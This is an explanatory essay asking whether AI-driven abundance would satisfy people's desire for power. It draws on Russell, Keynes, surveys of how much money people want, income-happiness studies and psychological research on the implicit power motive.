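# The desire for power and control, and whether material wealth satisfies it

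## What does it mean for wealth to leave the desire for power unsatisfied?

The desire for power is the wish to decide or change what happens to other people. Philosophers and social scientists have long disagreed about where it comes from. Some think it comes from other wants, and that people seek office or command because these bring money, safety or a policy they favour. Others think that many people want power for itself, and would still want it if every other need were met. The dispute now matters in practice because artificial intelligence may make the world far richer, and it bears on whether people would still fight over who controls AI if everyone were rich.

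The engineer Eric Drexler has argued at length for the hopeful view that abundance on that scale would remove most of the reason to fight. The companies building AI tend to speak of wealth and control as separate problems. OpenAI's *built for broad benefit* commits the company to spreading the benefits of AI as widely as possible and to keeping power from concentrating among a few companies, governments or individuals. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a podcaster in August 2026 that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI and leave nobody else a say, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026). A company's account of its own aims is weak evidence of how it will behave, but Altman's worry makes sense only if a person could receive a generous share of the wealth and still have no say.

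### Power over others, personal control, and control of AI

Power over others is the ability to decide or change what happens to other people. A shop manager who draws up the weekly rota has a little of it, because she decides who works on Saturday night. *Who wants Power?* (Gomez-Martinez and Herz, 2025) uses nearly the same definition and distinguishes power from personal control, or autonomy. Personal control is the ability to decide what happens to oneself, without interference from others. A freelancer who picks her own working hours has personal control but no say over anyone else's hours.

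Much of the literature mixes power over others with freedom from their influence. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of management research, Sturm and Antonakis (2015) define power between people as the discretion and means to enforce one's will over others, but they also include freedom from other people's influence. The earlier definitions they collect range from the ability to control others' outcomes (Thibaut and Kelley, 1959) to agency without influence by others (Lammers, Stoker and Stapel, 2009), which would fit even a person who lives alone and controls no one.

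Money buys a good deal of personal control, but it buys power over others less reliably. Someone with savings can leave a bad job, for example. In a later preface to Bertrand Russell's *Power* (1938), Samuel Brittan describes a rich man who wants a goat. The man can buy one from a willing seller, but he cannot force a particular owner to hand over a particular animal. Money can sometimes buy power over others when the seller is a politician, and Russell's own list of truly expensive purchases includes a corrupt legislature.

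Control of advanced AI is the authority to decide what the most capable AI systems are built to do, who may use them and whose orders they follow. People encounter a minor form of it whenever a chatbot declines a request, because someone at the company chose that rule for every user. Whoever holds this control has power over the users and does not depend on a system that someone else runs. A person might want a share of it for either reason. Even someone with no desire to command others can fear being at another's mercy, a fear that Thomas Hobbes thought was a main cause of conflict.

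### Four meanings of "insatiable"

Russell gave the best-known statement of the view that wealth does not satisfy the desire for power. In 1938 he wrote that the desire for commodities is finite and can be satisfied by a moderate income, while the desires for power and glory are "insatiable and infinite". He returned to the theme in his Nobel lecture, *What Desires Are Politically Important?* (Russell, 1950), where he moved freely between several claims. These need separating because evidence for one may not support the others.

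The strongest interpretation is that no amount of power is enough. Russell says that only omnipotence could completely satisfy the love of power. On this view, a mayor will want to govern the province and then the country, and will keep seeking more power until someone stops him.

A want can also return after a person has satisfied it, as hunger does some hours after a good dinner. Russell contrasts restless humanity with the boa constrictor, which eats, sleeps, and wakes when it needs another meal, but human hunger follows the same cycle. A want that returns every day can be modest each time.

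The desire for power can also grow as a person gains power. Russell says that experience of power greatly increases the love of it, and gives the example of well-to-do ladies before 1914, whose pleasure in commanding their servants rose steadily with age. The desire might grow for a while and then level off, so growth does not imply that no amount of power is enough.

Finally, a different good may fail to satisfy a want. A glass or two of water ends thirst, but no amount of bread will. Russell's most telling stories illustrate this kind of want. When the Prussian commander Blücher saw Napoleon's palaces in 1814, he thought the emperor a fool for going after Moscow when he already had all that. Baron Holstein, who by Russell's account controlled German foreign policy from 1890 to 1906, lived in a slum and refused every invitation to court. He knew secrets he could use to blackmail the Chancellor,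 and he used them to get the foreign policy he preferred, never to enrich himself.

Whether riches would end a contest over AI depends on whether money can make up for a lack of power. It can fail to do so even for someone whose wish for power is small, short-lived and not growing. A villager might want a vote on the route of a new road. One vote is enough for her, having it does not make her want another, and she loses interest once the road is open. Yet if the council shut her out and sent her a cheque instead, the money would not make up for losing the vote. Conversely, a tycoon might want to run ever more companies and still be willing to sell any of them at the right price. So a sceptic who shows that most people tire of office has not shown that money would have satisfied them instead.

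Russell's evidence should be discounted somewhat, because his cases are anecdotes about exceptional people and he himself says that the love of power is very unevenly distributed. Some of the cases hardly concern power over others. Newton wrote the *Principia* after a fellowship at Trinity had made his comfort certain, which shows that comfort does not make people idle but is little evidence of a desire to command. Russell includes him because he defines the love of power very broadly, as the wish to produce intended effects on the world, human or otherwise. By that definition, nearly every unmet desire brings some love of power with it, so the claim that power outlasts wealth becomes almost true by definition. The claim is worth testing only if power means power over other people. Brittan concluded that the power motive remains a possible explanation of social life, but that Russell had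 not established it as supreme.

### How the value of wealth falls

Satiation is the point at which more of a good adds nothing to a person's satisfaction. The philosopher Joseph Raz similarly distinguished satiable moral principles from insatiable ones. Edward (2022) explains in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?* that people can completely meet a satiable principle but can always satisfy an insatiable one to a higher degree. Raz considered the principle of making people happy satiable and the principle of maximising pleasure insatiable.

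John Maynard Keynes thought that many material goods would reach such a point. His essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) predicts that living standards in the advancing countries will rise between four and eight times within a century. It distinguishes absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which they feel only if satisfying the need lifts them above their neighbours. Keynes wrote that the absolute needs might soon be satisfied, meaning that people would prefer to put their further energies into something else. This is a looser test than satiation, since a person may turn to other things while still getting a little from extra income. Russell called the desire for commodities finite in 1938, but in 1950 he listed acquisitiveness among the infinite motives. He described two Estonian girls who had nearly starved in a famine.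 They had plenty to eat in his house, but spent their free time stealing potatoes to hoard. Perhaps the wish to own goods continues without limit even when people have all they want to use.

Diminishing marginal utility is a weaker condition than satiation. It means that each further unit of a good adds less satisfaction than the one before, though it may never add nothing. A common way to model it is logarithmic utility, in which satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. With logarithms to base 2:

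$10,000 → $20,000 → $40,000 → $80,000 (each step adds exactly 1 unit)

Under logarithmic utility, the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the wealth a person already has, so a dollar matters eight times as much at $10,000 as at $80,000. That value keeps shrinking as wealth grows but never reaches zero, and total satisfaction has no ceiling. Twenty doublings take a person from $10,000 to about $10.5 billion, and the next doubling adds as much satisfaction as the first did.

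The formula implies that the richer someone is, the more it costs to buy power from them. Suppose a woman values a position of power at one unit of satisfaction, however rich she is. She will give it up only for a sum that doubles her wealth, so her price is $100,000 if she has $100,000 and $1 billion if she has $1 billion. (In general, a position worth *k* units to someone with wealth *w* costs *w* × (2^*k* − 1).) Her desire for power is the same in both cases, but each extra dollar matters less to her when she is richer. If wealth stopped adding satisfaction beyond some point, then past that point no sum would persuade her, however slight her interest in the position. Real people may not follow this formula, but the price still rises with wealth wherever extra money matters less to the rich and power matters as much to them as before.

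### Substitution and rivalry

People who become wealthy might care less about power than they did before. Two goods are substitutes when having more of one makes people want the other less, as with tea and coffee. If wealth were a substitute for power, abundance alone would reduce competition for power.

In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), Keynes argued that the chance to make money gives dangerous human tendencies a fairly harmless outlet, and that without it they might emerge as cruelty or as a reckless pursuit of personal power. He thought it better for a man to tyrannise over his bank balance than over his fellow citizens. Some people had objected that the bank balance is only a means to tyranny over others, and Keynes replied that sometimes, at least, it is an alternative.

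Keynes gives no evidence for this, and he claims only that it is "sometimes" true. The idea is also hard to apply to a world that AI has made rich. In his account, the game of making money occupies the would-be tyrant, and the size of the winnings hardly matters. He thought that much lower stakes would serve once the players got used to them. But if everyone receives a fortune as their share of an automated economy, nobody has won it by playing that game. In his 1930 essay, Keynes even expected money-making to lose its prestige once plenty arrived, though he foresaw that many people of "intense, unsatisfied purposiveness" would still chase wealth unless they found a substitute. Together, the two passages suggest that abundance could weaken the outlet Keynes was relying on.

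The other obstacle is that economic growth does not create more power over others. Such power is a rival good, meaning that a person can have it only to the extent that others do not. Bread is also rival, since two people cannot eat the same slice, but a richer economy produces more bread. As Russell observed, everyone might be fairly well off and enjoy some self-direction, but it is impossible for everyone to be a dictator.

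The economist Ugo Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, uses Robinson Crusoe and Friday to compare power with other goods. If Crusoe consumes a private good, Friday's share of it is zero, while a public good benefits them both. But if Crusoe exercises power, Friday's share is negative, because Friday is subject to that power. Pagano calls such goods positional and expects people to over-invest in them, because each side spends to get ahead and their efforts largely cancel out. One of his examples is national security, which is a public good among citizens of the same country. But when one country becomes more secure, a rival can become less secure, and the result is an arms race.

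*Polycentric Status Contests* (2025) extends this idea to the future of rich societies, arguing that zero-sum contests over position become more prominent as economic growth meets basic needs. The argument rests on a model and concerns status at least as much as power. Rivalry is also milder in daily life than Pagano's plus and minus signs imply, since a manager who sets the rota at work may take orders from the choirmaster at choir practice. The scarcity is most severe where people want the final say over the same thing.

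### Power as a means and power as an end

How much of the desire for power would remain under abundance depends on why people want power. In 1938, Russell distinguished wanting power as a means from wanting it as an end. "The man who desires power as a means has first some other desire", and seeks a position from which to fulfil it. The man who desires power as an end chooses his objective by his chances of securing it. One politician enters public life to see certain measures enacted, while another adopts whichever programme looks most likely to bring personal success. Economists now distinguish the instrumental value of power, which is its worth as a means to something else, from its intrinsic value, which is its worth to the holder beyond anything they obtain with it.

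The distinction matters because someone who wants power as a means could, in principle, be satisfied by getting the end without the power. If a politician wants office in order to get a hospital built, a rival can build the hospital. If an investor wants a seat on the board to protect her money, a guarantee may be enough if she trusts whoever gives it. These substitutes don't satisfy someone who wants to be the one deciding. Gomez-Martinez and Herz add that an intrinsic motive would help explain why people pursue power, or hold on to it, when its benefits are small or uncertain.

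Wealth, though, is only one of the ends that power serves. A campaigner who seeks a say over AI to keep it out of weapons has a wholly instrumental motive, which a change of policy might satisfy but wealth would not. The desire for power could therefore persist amid abundance even if nobody valued power for itself.

Russell also doubted that the two motives stay separate for long. He wrote that love of power for its own sake "is sure to arise in the course of an active career". A minister who took office to pass one law may find, ten years after it passed, that she doesn't want to leave. By then, the offer that would have satisfied her at the start may no longer be enough.

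## Does the wish for money and goods run out?

Russell gave different answers to this question in 1938 and 1950, supporting both with stories but no measurements. Researchers have since asked thousands of people how much money they would want if they could have any amount, and compared the happiness of people with very different incomes.

### How much money people would choose

Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, asked 7,860 people on six continents to imagine an "absolutely ideal life", realistic or not, and choose how much money they would want in it. Bain (2022), in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*, explains that the researchers framed the choice as an imaginary lottery so that people wouldn't choose a modest sum just because they dreaded the long hours or risks that getting rich usually takes.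 The eight prizes ranged from $10,000 to $100 billion, each ten times the one before, and all had the same odds. The top prize would have made the winner the richest person in the world at the time.

Anyone with unlimited wants should choose the $100 billion, since it costs no more than the $10,000 and is just as likely. The share of people who did so ranged from 8% to 39% across countries. In 86% of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. Most Americans, by contrast, wanted the equivalent of at least €95 million (roughly $100 million), according to CORDIS's *So you want to be very rich?*. A country's level of economic development made no difference to whether its people had unlimited wants.

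Ten million dollars spread over the rest of a person's life provides a very comfortable income, but nowhere near a billionaire's. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* reports the study's calculation that $1 million comes to $25,000 a year for a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78. At that rate, $10 million comes to $250,000 a year.

Taken literally, these answers imply satiation, not just diminishing marginal utility. Someone who picks $10 million turns down $100 million at the same odds. If the other $90 million would add even a little satisfaction, she should take it. Her wish for money has a limit, perhaps because she would run out of things to buy or because she expects great wealth to bring trouble, such as quarrels with relatives.

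There are good reasons not to take the answers so literally. Nobody won anything, so people lost nothing by giving a modest answer, which may have felt like the decent one to give. The options also rose in tenfold steps, so someone who wanted $30 million had to round up or down. More seriously, the answers are forecasts, and probably few of the people making them had ever had $10 million. They may not have foreseen that a winner who bought the house she always wanted might then start to want a boat.

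When economists call wants insatiable, they often mean that new wants replace old ones as people get richer. Some economists in the survey cited work by the economist Richard Easterlin, who used an American study that ran from 1975 to 1991. Participants reported which of ten goods, including a second car, a vacation home and travel, they had and which they wanted. Easterlin concluded that as incomes rose, people went on wanting about two more goods than they had. But Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalysed the full dataset of 11,865 people and found that about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and that people with higher incomes had fewer unfulfilled wants on average.

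A list of ten goods leaves things out, and reviewers treated this as a fatal flaw. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, Bain replies that Easterlin's work had the same flaw, and that only about half the respondents said they wanted a lot of money or a job that paid much more than average. That share rose between the 1970s and the 1990s, so people's limits can change. Bain is openly campaigning against an economic doctrine, but the disagreement may be smaller than the title suggests. One journal editor who rejected the paper wrote that the number of economists who believe in literal non-satiation is "very, very small".

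### Whether more money keeps making people happier

The amount of money people want can be higher or lower than the amount that would make them happiest, so studies of happiness test satiation more directly than a lottery question does. These studies mainly measure emotional well-being, which is how people feel from day to day, and life evaluation, which is how they rate their life when they stop to think about it.

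Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 survey responses from Americans. People rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and these ratings rose with income across the whole range. Emotional well-being rose only until about $75,000 a year. People with incomes above $120,000 were no more cheerful, and no less sad or stressed, than people with incomes of $90,000 to $120,000.

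When happiness is plotted against income in dollars, the curve looks nearly flat at high incomes, and Kahneman and Deaton warn that many researchers have mistaken this for satiation, the point past which more money adds nothing. They prefer a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples of income. A straight line on that scale matches logarithmic utility, in which each extra dollar adds less than the last but always adds something. If there were satiation, the line would go flat on the logarithmic scale too. Kahneman and Deaton found that it did for daily emotions but not for life evaluation.

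*Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (Killingsworth, 2021) cast doubt on the plateau in daily emotions. A smartphone app prompted 33,391 employed American adults at random moments to report how they felt, on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". They answered about 1.7 million times. Their well-being rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109) and above it (0.110). The difference in well-being between households on $20,000 and $60,000 was as large as that between households on $60,000 and $180,000. Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau appeared because the questions allowed only yes-or-no answers. High earners had already given the best available answer well over 80% of the time, which left little room to report feeling better.

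Kahneman and Killingsworth worked together to resolve their disagreement, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) reanalysed the smartphone data and found a plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20%, whose well-being rose with income up to about $100,000 and then almost stopped rising, perhaps because money does little for bereavement or clinical depression. In the middle of the range, well-being kept rising steadily, and among the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000 than below. All these differences are small. The median person on $250,000 was only about five points happier, out of 100, than the median person on $15,000.

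Other researchers soon questioned the $100,000 threshold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, pointed out that it came from the 2010 study, not the smartphone data. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, estimated the threshold from the data and found one at around $200,000, with no further gain above it for happy or unhappy people. But Bennedsen's method allows well-being to jump suddenly at the threshold. Derlin, Keldenich and Knabe (2026), in *Connecting the dots*, fitted a line without such jumps and found that well-being kept rising past $200,000. The best-fitting bend in the line moved to about $500,000, an income that only 1.2% of the participants exceeded. Data from the same 33,391 people can therefore show a plateau at $200,000, a possible one at $500,000, or none on average, depending on the shape of the line. There is no good evidence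 that the average person's well-being stops rising with income below $500,000 a year, and these data include too few people above that level to tell what happens there.

Evidence on the very rich comes from other studies. Killingsworth later compared the smartphone group with millionaires from around the world and members of the Forbes 400, a list of the wealthiest Americans. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*, the wealthy groups rated their satisfaction with life at close to 6 out of 7, against just above 4 for people on low incomes. The data came from separate surveys, and the wealthy groups did not report their moment-to-moment feelings. *The Happiness of Millionaires*, by Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues, compared more than four thousand millionaires with one another. The richer ones were modestly happier, but only above $8 million in one sample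 and $10 million in the other.

It is also unclear how much of the link between income and happiness is causal. Rohrer and Wenz (2024), in *Inappropriate causal assumptions underlie Killingsworth, Kahneman, and Mellers' conclusions*, object that the joint reanalysis compares people with different incomes without adjusting for other differences between them. Cheerful people may earn more, for instance. Killingsworth's original study did adjust for age, gender, marriage and education, and most of the link remained, but that does not rule out other causes.

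AI abundance would make whole societies richer, so changes within countries are especially relevant. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, followed 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. People felt better day to day in richer countries, and also when their own country was richer than its average for the period. A doubling of national income was associated with emotional well-being about 0.6 points higher on a ten-point scale. The gains shrank somewhat as a country grew richer, but the comparison between countries showed no sign of a limit. These findings too are associations, and Europe has never seen growth on the scale that AI might bring.

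Extra money may matter mainly for the control it gives people over their own lives, rather than for the goods it buys. Killingsworth asked people how far they felt in control of their lives, and their answers accounted for 74% of the link between income and well-being. "Money buys you freedom over the things you want to do," he says in The Hustle's *How much money does happiness cost in 2026?*. The 74% figure does not prove that money improves well-being by increasing control, since happy people may simply feel more in charge. But if money does work this way, it could keep raising well-being after people have all the goods they want, by giving them more personal control rather than power over others.

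The lottery answers are broadly consistent with the happiness studies. Someone who stops at $10 million, which is $250,000 a year for forty years, is within the range where researchers disagree about a plateau. She may give up a little happiness, but so little that she has better things to think about, which is all that Keynes's looser test requires.

### The people who chose the top prize

Bain and Bongiorno found that the people who took the $100 billion cared more about power, success and independence than the rest did. They also tended to be younger and to live in cities, but gender, education and social class made no meaningful difference. They were more common in countries where people accept inequality more readily and focus more on the group. Almost 40% of the Indonesian sample chose the top prize, compared with fewer than 20% in the United Kingdom. China ranks high on both acceptance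 of inequality and focus on the group, but according to the University of Exeter's *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, few people there had unlimited wants.

Someone with $100 billion would have to spend nearly $7 million a day to use it up in forty years. They would run out of houses and holidays to buy long before the money was gone, and would have to turn to companies, newspapers or political campaigns, which bring some power over other people. So some people who want unlimited money may want it partly for the power, as billionaires who go into politics perhaps do.

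Participants with unlimited wants gave a kinder explanation, as they were more likely to say that they would use the money to help others. Yet when they ranked their values, helping others mattered no more to them than to other participants. They may have been trying to look generous. But large-scale giving also gives donors power over others, such as deciding which town gets a hospital, so a person could sincerely want both to help and to have that power.

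The overlap between unlimited wants and valuing power is only a correlation, and it has other possible explanations. Someone who values independence may want a fortune so that nobody can give her orders, which is a wish for control over her own life. Some people may have taken the biggest prize because it was free. The overlap may also come from the meaning of "power", which in the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used list of values includes control over resources as well as people. If the participants understood it that way, those who wanted the most money would score high on power almost by definition.

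Still, the survey suggests a narrower contrast between wealth and power than the one Russell drew in 1938. Most people want a limited amount of consumption, which abundance could plausibly provide. A minority's wish for money has no such limit, and for some of them it may be partly a wish for power, which more goods would not satisfy. This minority includes up to two in five people in some countries, far more than a contest over control requires. The survey does not show whether the majority's wish for power is also limited, because Bain and Bongiorno asked how much money people wanted in their ideal life, not how much power over others.

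## What is the power motive, and how do psychologists measure it?

Psychologists define the power motive, or need for power, as a lasting disposition to find it rewarding to affect other people. They have been trying to measure it since the 1950s. In *Implicit motives*, Schultheiss and Köllner (2021) describe people with a strong power motive as enjoying having a physical, mental or emotional impact on others and disliking it when others have an impact on them.

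A sergeant has an impact on recruits by commanding them, but a comedian also has an impact by making a room laugh, and a teacher by changing a pupil's mind. Someone can therefore have a strong power motive without wanting to rule anybody.

### From Murray to Schultheiss

The American psychologist Henry Murray drew up a list of 20 human needs in 1938. According to Schüler, Baumann and colleagues in *Implicit motives and basic psychological needs*, the list included achievement, affiliation and dominance, and Murray also described a wish for autonomy, meaning a wish to resist influence and coercion. He and Christiana Morgan had already published the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people make up stories about ambiguous pictures. The idea was that people's needs would show in what their characters did. Murray used psychodynamic theory, the tradition that began with Freud, to decide which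 parts of a story revealed a need.

David McClelland and John Atkinson replaced that theory with experiments. *Implicit motives* (Schultheiss, Rösch and colleagues, 2010) explains that they aroused a need in one group of people but not in another, then compared the stories the two groups wrote. They counted whatever appeared more often in the aroused group's stories as a sign of the need. They inferred that the need was always strong in a person who wrote many such passages without having it aroused.

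*A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation Arousal, Reward and Frustration* (Schultheiss, 2007) reports that other psychologists then did the same for power. Joseph Veroff compared stories by candidates in student elections with stories by students who weren't running. James Uleman compared students who played a powerful experimenter with students who were ordinary participants. David Winter ran further experiments, including one that compared charismatic speeches with travel reports, and in 1973 he combined the results into a single scoring system. Oliver Schultheiss has since studied how the motive relates to hormones and learning.

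### Scoring a story

In the modern version, the Picture Story Exercise, participants look at four to eight pictures of people in everyday situations, such as two women working in a laboratory or a ship's captain talking to a passenger, and write a short story about each one. Coders then search the stories for characters who take forceful action, give help or advice that nobody asked for, try to control or persuade others, try to impress people, stir up strong emotions in them, or worry about reputation.

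Suppose someone writes this story about the captain and the passenger:

| Sentence | What a coder would count |
|---|---|
| The captain orders Mr Hale back to his cabin. | An attempt to control someone |
| Hale argues that he has sailed through worse storms. | An attempt to persuade |
| The captain describes what happened to the last man who stayed on deck, and Hale turns pale. | A strong emotion stirred up in someone else |
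| Without being asked, the captain lends him a life jacket. | Unsolicited help |
| They go below and eat their soup. | Nothing |

The real manuals have more detailed rules, but this story would score about four. The score doesn't depend on who wins the argument or whether the captain is kind. If the two men had been old friends who were delighted to meet, the coder would have counted signs of the affiliation motive instead.

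Coders must agree with an expert's scoring more than 85% of the time before they score real stories, and two trained coders usually agree on 80% to 100% of what they score. The scoring is therefore consistent, but the meaning of a high score is less clear because the life jacket and the order count equally.

### Why questionnaires measure something else

Asking people whether they like power would be much easier, but their answers have almost nothing to do with their stories. The usual figure for the overlap, less than 1% of the variance, comes from William Spangler's 1992 review, which looked only at the achievement motive. He found an average correlation of 0.088 between the two kinds of measure. (Squaring a correlation gives the share of variance that two measures have in common, here about 0.8%.) *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner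 and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 56 samples with 6,151 people and covered power as well. For power, the correlation was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The difference between writing a story and ticking a box doesn't seem to fully explain why the two methods disagree. Schultheiss and others tested this explanation with a questionnaire that used the same pictures as the story exercise and asked about the same themes. Its results matched those of an ordinary questionnaire but not those of the stories.

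McClelland concluded that people have two separate sets of motives. Implicit motives work outside awareness and show up in stories, while explicit motives are the ones people ascribe to themselves. Alternatively, people may know they like power but not admit it, since it sounds worse than liking achievement or friendship. Köllner and Schultheiss expected some concealment, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the correlations between implicit and explicit measures are also very low for achievement and affiliation, at 0.14 and 0.12.

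In the lottery survey, the people who chose $100 billion rated power as more important to them than others did. These ratings measured explicit values, so these people may or may not have had a strong power motive in McClelland's sense.

According to Schultheiss and Köllner, implicit motives are better at predicting spontaneous behaviour and performance, and explicit motives are better at predicting deliberate choices, though there are exceptions. In one study of the achievement motive, people with high story scores did better at arithmetic but were no more likely to volunteer to lead a group. Questionnaire answers did predict who volunteered. Deciding whether to give up control for money is a deliberate choice, so a questionnaire might predict it better than story scores would.

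### Are the scores reliable?

Critics have attacked the picture-story measure on statistical grounds since at least 1972. One complaint is that people's scores change too much between tests. A retest correlation of 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank, and 0 would mean that the first ranking did not predict the second. Across the three main motives, the average correlation is 0.71 after a day, 0.60 after a week, 0.52 after a month and 0.37 after a year. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives*, a 2018 review, projects a correlation of 0.25 after ten years. It also lists results for power alone, some of which are lower. Among 110 people whom Winter tested twice, a year apart, the correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.30.

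The instructions may be part of the problem. People who have already written about a captain and a storm may think they should write a new story the next time. Winter and Abigail Stewart tested 70 students twice, about a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.61 when the students were free to repeat their stories, but only 0.27 when they wrote different ones. Winter also thought that some of the change over longer periods was real, because people learn from experience.

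The other complaint is that the measure has low internal consistency. Someone may fill the captain's story with threats and persuasion and then write about the laboratory without any. In most personality tests, that would suggest that the items don't measure the same thing. Defenders have answered in several ways:

- Atkinson and David Birch argued that a need weakens for a while once a person has expressed it, so a story full of power makes the next one less likely to be. Lang (2014), in *A dynamic Thurstonian item response theory of motive expression*, built a statistical model on this idea to explain how an inconsistent test could still predict behaviour.
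- Schultheiss and colleagues think that each picture stands for a type of situation, and that a person may seek influence at work but not at home. They found that people's patterns of response to particular pictures were moderately stable over two weeks, even when the pictures came in a different order. Another team found the same over 18 months.
- Gruber and Kreuzpointner, in *Measuring the Reliability of Picture Story Exercises like the TAT*, obtained higher reliability by treating the scoring categories, rather than the pictures, as the items of the test.

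These replies deal with internal consistency better than with change over time. A correlation of 0.37 means this year's scores account for only about 14% of the variation in next year's. That may be enough to compare large groups, but it is a poor basis for predicting what a particular chief executive or general will want in five years.

### What high scorers do

People with high scores are more likely to reach the top levels of management in large hierarchical companies. *Power is the great motivator* (McClelland, 2003) argues that a top manager's need for power should exceed the need to be liked. But high scorers also tend to make decisions without much input from subordinates and to fall for flattery.

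Outside work, people with a strong power motive place riskier bets when gambling and report more sexual activity. Schultheiss (2008), in *Implicit motives*, adds that they are more likely to buy extravagant cars and other goods, which he attributes to a wish for attention. If he is right, some of the demand for luxuries comes from a wish to have an impact on other people, and it might not fade when everyone can afford the same car.

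Researchers have linked high power motive scores to alcohol abuse, but drinking also raises the scores. McClelland and colleagues invited men to parties and a bar, and collected stories from them before and after they drank. The later stories contained more about power. McClelland proposed that alcohol makes men feel stronger.

Yet high scorers are also drawn to teaching, and some studies link the motive to volunteering and to greater involvement in raising children. High scorers who often use negations such as "not" in speech or writing tend to seek influence more tactfully. Psychologists treat frequent use of negations as a sign of self-restraint. When Schultheiss and Joachim Brunstein filmed people arguing about animal experiments, viewers found the high scorers more persuasive than others, mainly because of their gestures and fluent speech, but no pushier or less friendly.

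These are associations, mostly from studies that compared people at one point in time. A manager may have a high score because years of managing have made power familiar to her. Still, the findings suggest that people can express the power motive in many ways, most of which don't involve final authority over anything.

### Testosterone and winning

If power is rewarding in itself, winning should have some effect on the body even when little depends on the outcome. Schultheiss and colleagues tested this with rigged contests. Same-sex pairs competed over several rounds at a task that involved repeating a complicated sequence of movements. The researchers decided in advance who would win most of the rounds, and took saliva samples before and after the contest.

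In three studies of young men in the United States and Germany, those with a strong power motive had a larger rise in testosterone after winning a contest and a larger fall after losing one. The difference appeared 15 to 20 minutes afterwards. Women with a strong power motive, by contrast, had a rise in testosterone whether they won or lost. In a later study, such women's estradiol, a form of oestrogen, rose after a win and fell after a defeat, and the effect was still detectable a day later.

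The contests also affected learning, in both men and women. People with a strong power motive learned the sequence better if they won and worse if they lost, although none of them knew there was anything to learn. Schultheiss and Köllner report that people with very low scores learned worse after a win and better after a defeat. Some people therefore seem to find it unpleasant to beat others, which fits Russell's remark that the love of power is very unevenly distributed.

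Most of this work comes from Schultheiss's own laboratory, and the detailed findings don't always agree. In one study, the change in testosterone explained why winners learned better but not why losers learned worse, and in another the reverse was true. The results are still some of the best evidence that power has intrinsic value for some people, since beating a stranger at a laboratory task brings little other benefit. They don't measure how much money those people would have given up to win.

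### Leaders' speeches and war

Winter adapted his scoring system to work on any text and applied it to the inaugural speeches of American presidents. According to Schultheiss's summary of the results, presidents whose speeches contained more power imagery were more likely to take the country to war, be assassinated, and be rated as great by historians. Winter found a similar link between power imagery and starting armed conflicts among South African leaders under apartheid. He also scored political documents from international crises and found that changes in the amount of power imagery were associated with whether a crisis ended peacefully or violently.

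Analyzing presidents' speeches is an ingenious way to study people who will never write stories for a psychologist, but the design has serious weaknesses. There have been fewer than 50 presidents, and assassins have killed only four, so a single case can make a large difference to the results. Presidents often have help with their speeches, and the speeches are meant to please an audience.

The biggest problem is that the same events can shape both a president's speech and whether war follows. Abraham Lincoln, one of the high scorers, took office in 1861 after seven states had declared their secession from the Union. Almost anyone in his position would have talked about force and authority. The crisis documents have the same problem, because a government that is about to fight has reason to write about fighting. Historians may also admire some presidents for winning wars, in which case the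 link between power scores and greatness partly reflects the link between power scores and war.

Winter's findings are therefore suggestive at best. If they are right, leaders' motives matter a good deal for everyone else. But the studies compared leaders with one another and did not test whether being richer would have made any of them want power less.

### Whether the motive can be satisfied

In this tradition, a motive is a recurring concern. According to Atkinson and Birch, a need that has weakened has no further effect until something in the surroundings arouses it again. In *Improving the assessment of implicit motives using IRT*, Runge, Lang and colleagues treat this weakening as a basic process of motivation.

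That is a temporary form of satiation. A head teacher who wins over a difficult meeting on Monday may have no wish to persuade anybody that evening, but be ready to do it again when another meeting comes up on Thursday. Her desire returns, as hunger does, but nothing in the account implies that she will need a bigger meeting each time or eventually want control of the whole school district.

A recurring want could still be hard to compensate for with money, because a single payment has to make up for every later occasion when the want returns. Someone who sells her company may be content on the day she signs, but miss being in charge the first time she reads about a decision she would have made differently.

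The evidence for temporary satiation is weak, however. It comes largely from attempts to explain why people's scores vary from one picture to the next, and Schultheiss and Köllner describe the results as inconsistent. Even if the effect is real, a motive that fades between two stories in the same sitting may not fade over a career. Sharon Jenkins followed 62 college-educated women for 14 years and found that the power motive rose among those whose jobs gave them regular influence over others, such as teachers and psychotherapists, and fell among those whose jobs gave them little influence. The women chose their own jobs, so the jobs may not have caused the change, but the study found no sign that years of influence weakened the motive.

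The theory gives little reason to expect wealth to satisfy the power motive. Each motive responds to its own kind of reward, and the reward for the power motive is having an impact on people. Money would satisfy it only if the owner used the money to have such an impact. Studies of six samples from the United States and Germany give some support to the general idea, though they were not about money. In these samples, progress towards personal goals made people happier only if the goals suited their implicit motives.

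Nobody seems to have directly tested whether people's power motive falls when they become richer. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* covers 39 studies of how motives change or stay the same, dealing with age, training, jobs and hormones, among other things, but none examined this question. A good test would collect stories from people before and after a large inheritance or lottery win, and compare them with stories from people who got nothing.

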